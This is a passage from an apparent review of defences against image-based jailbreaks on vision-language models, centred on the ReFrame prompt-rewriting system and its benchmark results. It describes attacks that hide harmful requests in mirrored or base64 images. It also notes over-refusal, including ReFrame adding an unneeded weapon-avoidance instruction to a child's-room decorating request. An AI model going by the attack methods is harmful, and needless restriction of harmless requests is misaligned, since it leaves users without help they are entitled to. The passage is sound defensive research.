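Both defences rely on a generator that refuses unsafe requests when they are stated plainly, and a language model can become less able to do this when developers extend it to accept images. Most of these models combine a language model with a vision encoder, which converts a picture into numbers, and an adapter, which puts those numbers into a form the language model can use. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) describes this design and warns that adding vision disrupts the language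 model's safety training.

*SafeBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares multimodal models with the language models inside them. The full benchmark pairs 2,300 harmful questions with matching images, and a panel of five language models judges the answers. Four of the underlying language models almost never gave harmful answers across categories. The table shows how often the multimodal models built on those four did.

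| Language model | Multimodal model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-Vision | 1.2% |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat | 10.4% |
| InternLM2-20B | InternVL 1.5 | 21.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 30.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.4% |

So the complete system's rate could be anywhere from 1% to 36% even when the language model's rate was near zero. The safety ranking could also reverse. Qwen-7B was less safe than Qwen2-7B, but the multimodal model built on Qwen-7B was safer than both of those built on Qwen2-7B. Ying and colleagues conclude that a multimodal model's safety depends on the training used to build it as well as on the safety of its language model.

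The paper compared the language models on a smaller set of 500 questions, so the near-zero rates and the percentages in the table come from different tests. The table omits Mistral-7B because the paper describes it both as less well aligned than most of the other models and as similar in safety to InternLM2 and Qwen2-7B.

SafeBench's comparison also changes two things at once, because the multimodal models had extra training and received an image with each question. *MMAligner* (2026) isolates the effect of the input by testing the same four multimodal models with and without images. Adding images lowered their refusal rate for unsafe requests by an average of 31.61%, and two of the models refused less than 5% of the time. Of the answers that weren't refusals, 83–98% still showed that the model had recognised the harmful purpose. *MMAligner* doesn't test the original language models, but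 its results support the view that safety with text alone is a poor guide to safety with images.

A rewriter that describes the danger in an image could help if the generator handles danger better in words, and two recent papers suggest that it may. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) studied Qwen2-VL and concluded that its language model has safety knowledge, but that signs of danger in the image weaken from layer to layer and fail to reach the region of the model's internal representation associated with unsafe content. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined ten models and found 48 to 130 neurons in each that were important for refusing harmful text. Disabling them lowered refusal rates by 9 to 33 percentage points. The handling of harmful images was much less concentrated.

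### ReFrame and the image as evidence

Jiang, Rong and colleagues (2026) built a rewriter of this kind in *ReFrame*. In one example, a user writes that walking in the opposite direction feels like using a free treadmill and asks for a tweet about it. Only the image shows that the user means walking the wrong way on an escalator. The generator wrote a cheerful tweet, but when the prompt included a reminder to consider hidden risks, it warned about falls and offered a safer tweet. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the relevant safety knowledge, but the obvious task took priority.

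ReFrame uses a small vision-language model, normally Qwen3-VL-8B, which the operator runs locally. The model first writes two notes about the prompt and image. The risk card states what the user seems to want, what the answer should avoid and whether the prompt needs a safety rewrite. The utility card lists the harmless parts worth keeping, describes the relevant contents of the image and recommends whether to pass the image on.

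The same model then uses both cards to prepare the generator's input. If the request is safe, the model keeps as much of the user's wording as possible and may add a short description of the image. If the request is unsafe, it writes a new prompt that explains the risk and asks for help with a related, legitimate goal. It can also withhold the image and use the description instead.

For example, a user asks for fishing techniques beside a river, and the photograph shows a no-fishing sign. The risk card identifies the sign as the problem. ReFrame then rewrites the prompt as a request for lawful alternatives, such as checking permits and finding places where fishing is allowed, and gives the generator a description of the sign instead of the photograph. Like backtranslation, ReFrame makes the problem explicit, but it also changes the request, much as an image-prompt rewriter would.

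### What ReFrame changed

Jiang and colleagues used five safety benchmarks. MM-SafetyBench, MML-mirror and MML-base64 each contain 1,180 jailbreaks that put some or all of a harmful request in an image. SIUO has 167 cases like the escalator, where the text and image seem harmless separately but are risky together. MOSSBench has 300 harmless requests that models tend to refuse. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for safety and usefulness, and the table gives the averages across the five benchmarks.

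| Generator | Safety, alone | Safety, ReFrame | Usefulness, alone | Usefulness, ReFrame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.3 | 98.3 | 58.0 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 98.4 | 75.7 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 69.5 | 98.1 | 75.4 | 95.9 |

About 85% of GPT-4.1's safety gain came from the two MML sets, where its scores rose from below 24 to above 99. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt, without a rewriter, raised GPT-4.1's average safety score to 78.8, an increase nearly half as large as ReFrame's. With Gemini, the reminder achieved only a quarter of ReFrame's gain, and with Qwen a sixth.

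On MML-mirror, GPT-4.1's usefulness score rose from 49.6 to 98.7 even though ReFrame replaces the harmful task with a different one. The judge evidently gave high scores to helpful advice on a related subject, so the score doesn't measure how much of the original request ReFrame preserved.

On MOSSBench, where the requests are harmless, GPT-4.1's usefulness rose from 84.0 to 95.9 with ReFrame. ReFrame still edits some of these requests more than necessary. When a user asked for ideas for decorating a child's study area, it flagged the request for a safety rewrite because the photograph included a grenade-shaped ornament. The new prompt kept the decorating task but added an instruction to avoid anything resembling a weapon.

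Jiang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on ordinary questions about images, where ReFrame raised average accuracy from 37.3% to 46.0%. Most of the gain came from POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about what an image contains, where accuracy rose from 35.8% to 63.8%. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 35.8% score suggests a problem with the test or the answer format. On the mathematics and physics questions, ReFrame added only two correct answers out of 60 in each subject. These results suggest that ReFrame does little harm to ordinary tasks, but they are weak evidence that it improves them. ECSO, an earlier defence that converts images to text, got only 5% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 35% for GPT-4.1 alone, so it is important that a defence can pass the original image to the model.

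In a test that removed each card in turn, removing the risk card hurt performance most on MML-mirror and SIUO. Without the utility card, much of the safety gain remained, but answers were less useful. The whole process takes about 0.84 seconds per request.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ReFrame offers no guarantee against attacks that adapt to it, and that they tested mainly single messages. Paraphrasing's score on Vicuna fell from 80% to 4% under an adapted attack, so ReFrame's near-perfect scores on fixed jailbreaks may not hold against adapted ones.

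### Replacing ReFrame's rewriter or generator

Jiang and colleagues tested three rewriters with GPT-4.1 as the generator. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, is also ReFrame's standard rewriter for the other generators. The table shows safety scores before and after rewriting.

| Rewriter | Generator | MML-mirror | SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | GPT-4.1 | 23.4 → 99.7 | 69.6 → 88.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1 | 23.4 → 99.8 | 69.6 → 92.1 |
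| Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-4.1 | 23.4 → 98.5 | 69.6 → 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2 → 100.0 | 76.5 → 92.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-Flash | 34.8 → 99.9 | 70.8 → 90.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.6-35B | 30.1 → 100.0 | 74.7 → 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-235B | 14.3 → 99.9 | 73.0 → 80.1 |

On MML-mirror, every combination of rewriter and answering model scored at least 98.5, so neither choice mattered much. On SIUO, even the worst rewriter raised GPT-4.1's score by 16.5 points, and replacing it with the best added another 6.0. The largest rewriter did worst, but all three are Qwen models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about very different rewriters.

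Changing the generator made a bigger difference on SIUO. The five generators' scores were within 6.9 points of one another before rewriting, but with the 8B rewriter they ranged from 80.1 to 92.5, a gap of 12.4 points. VALOR's rewriters, by contrast, narrowed the gap between image generators.

The rewriter ran with its randomness turned off, so all five generators should have received nearly the same rewritten prompts. The wider gap probably reflects how well each generator followed them, although the judge's errors and the small number of prompts could explain some of it. A text generator told to explain a risk and suggest a safer alternative still has to work out much of the answer itself. Qwen3-VL-235B gained only 7.1 points from the rewritten prompts, while GPT-4.1 gained 22.5.
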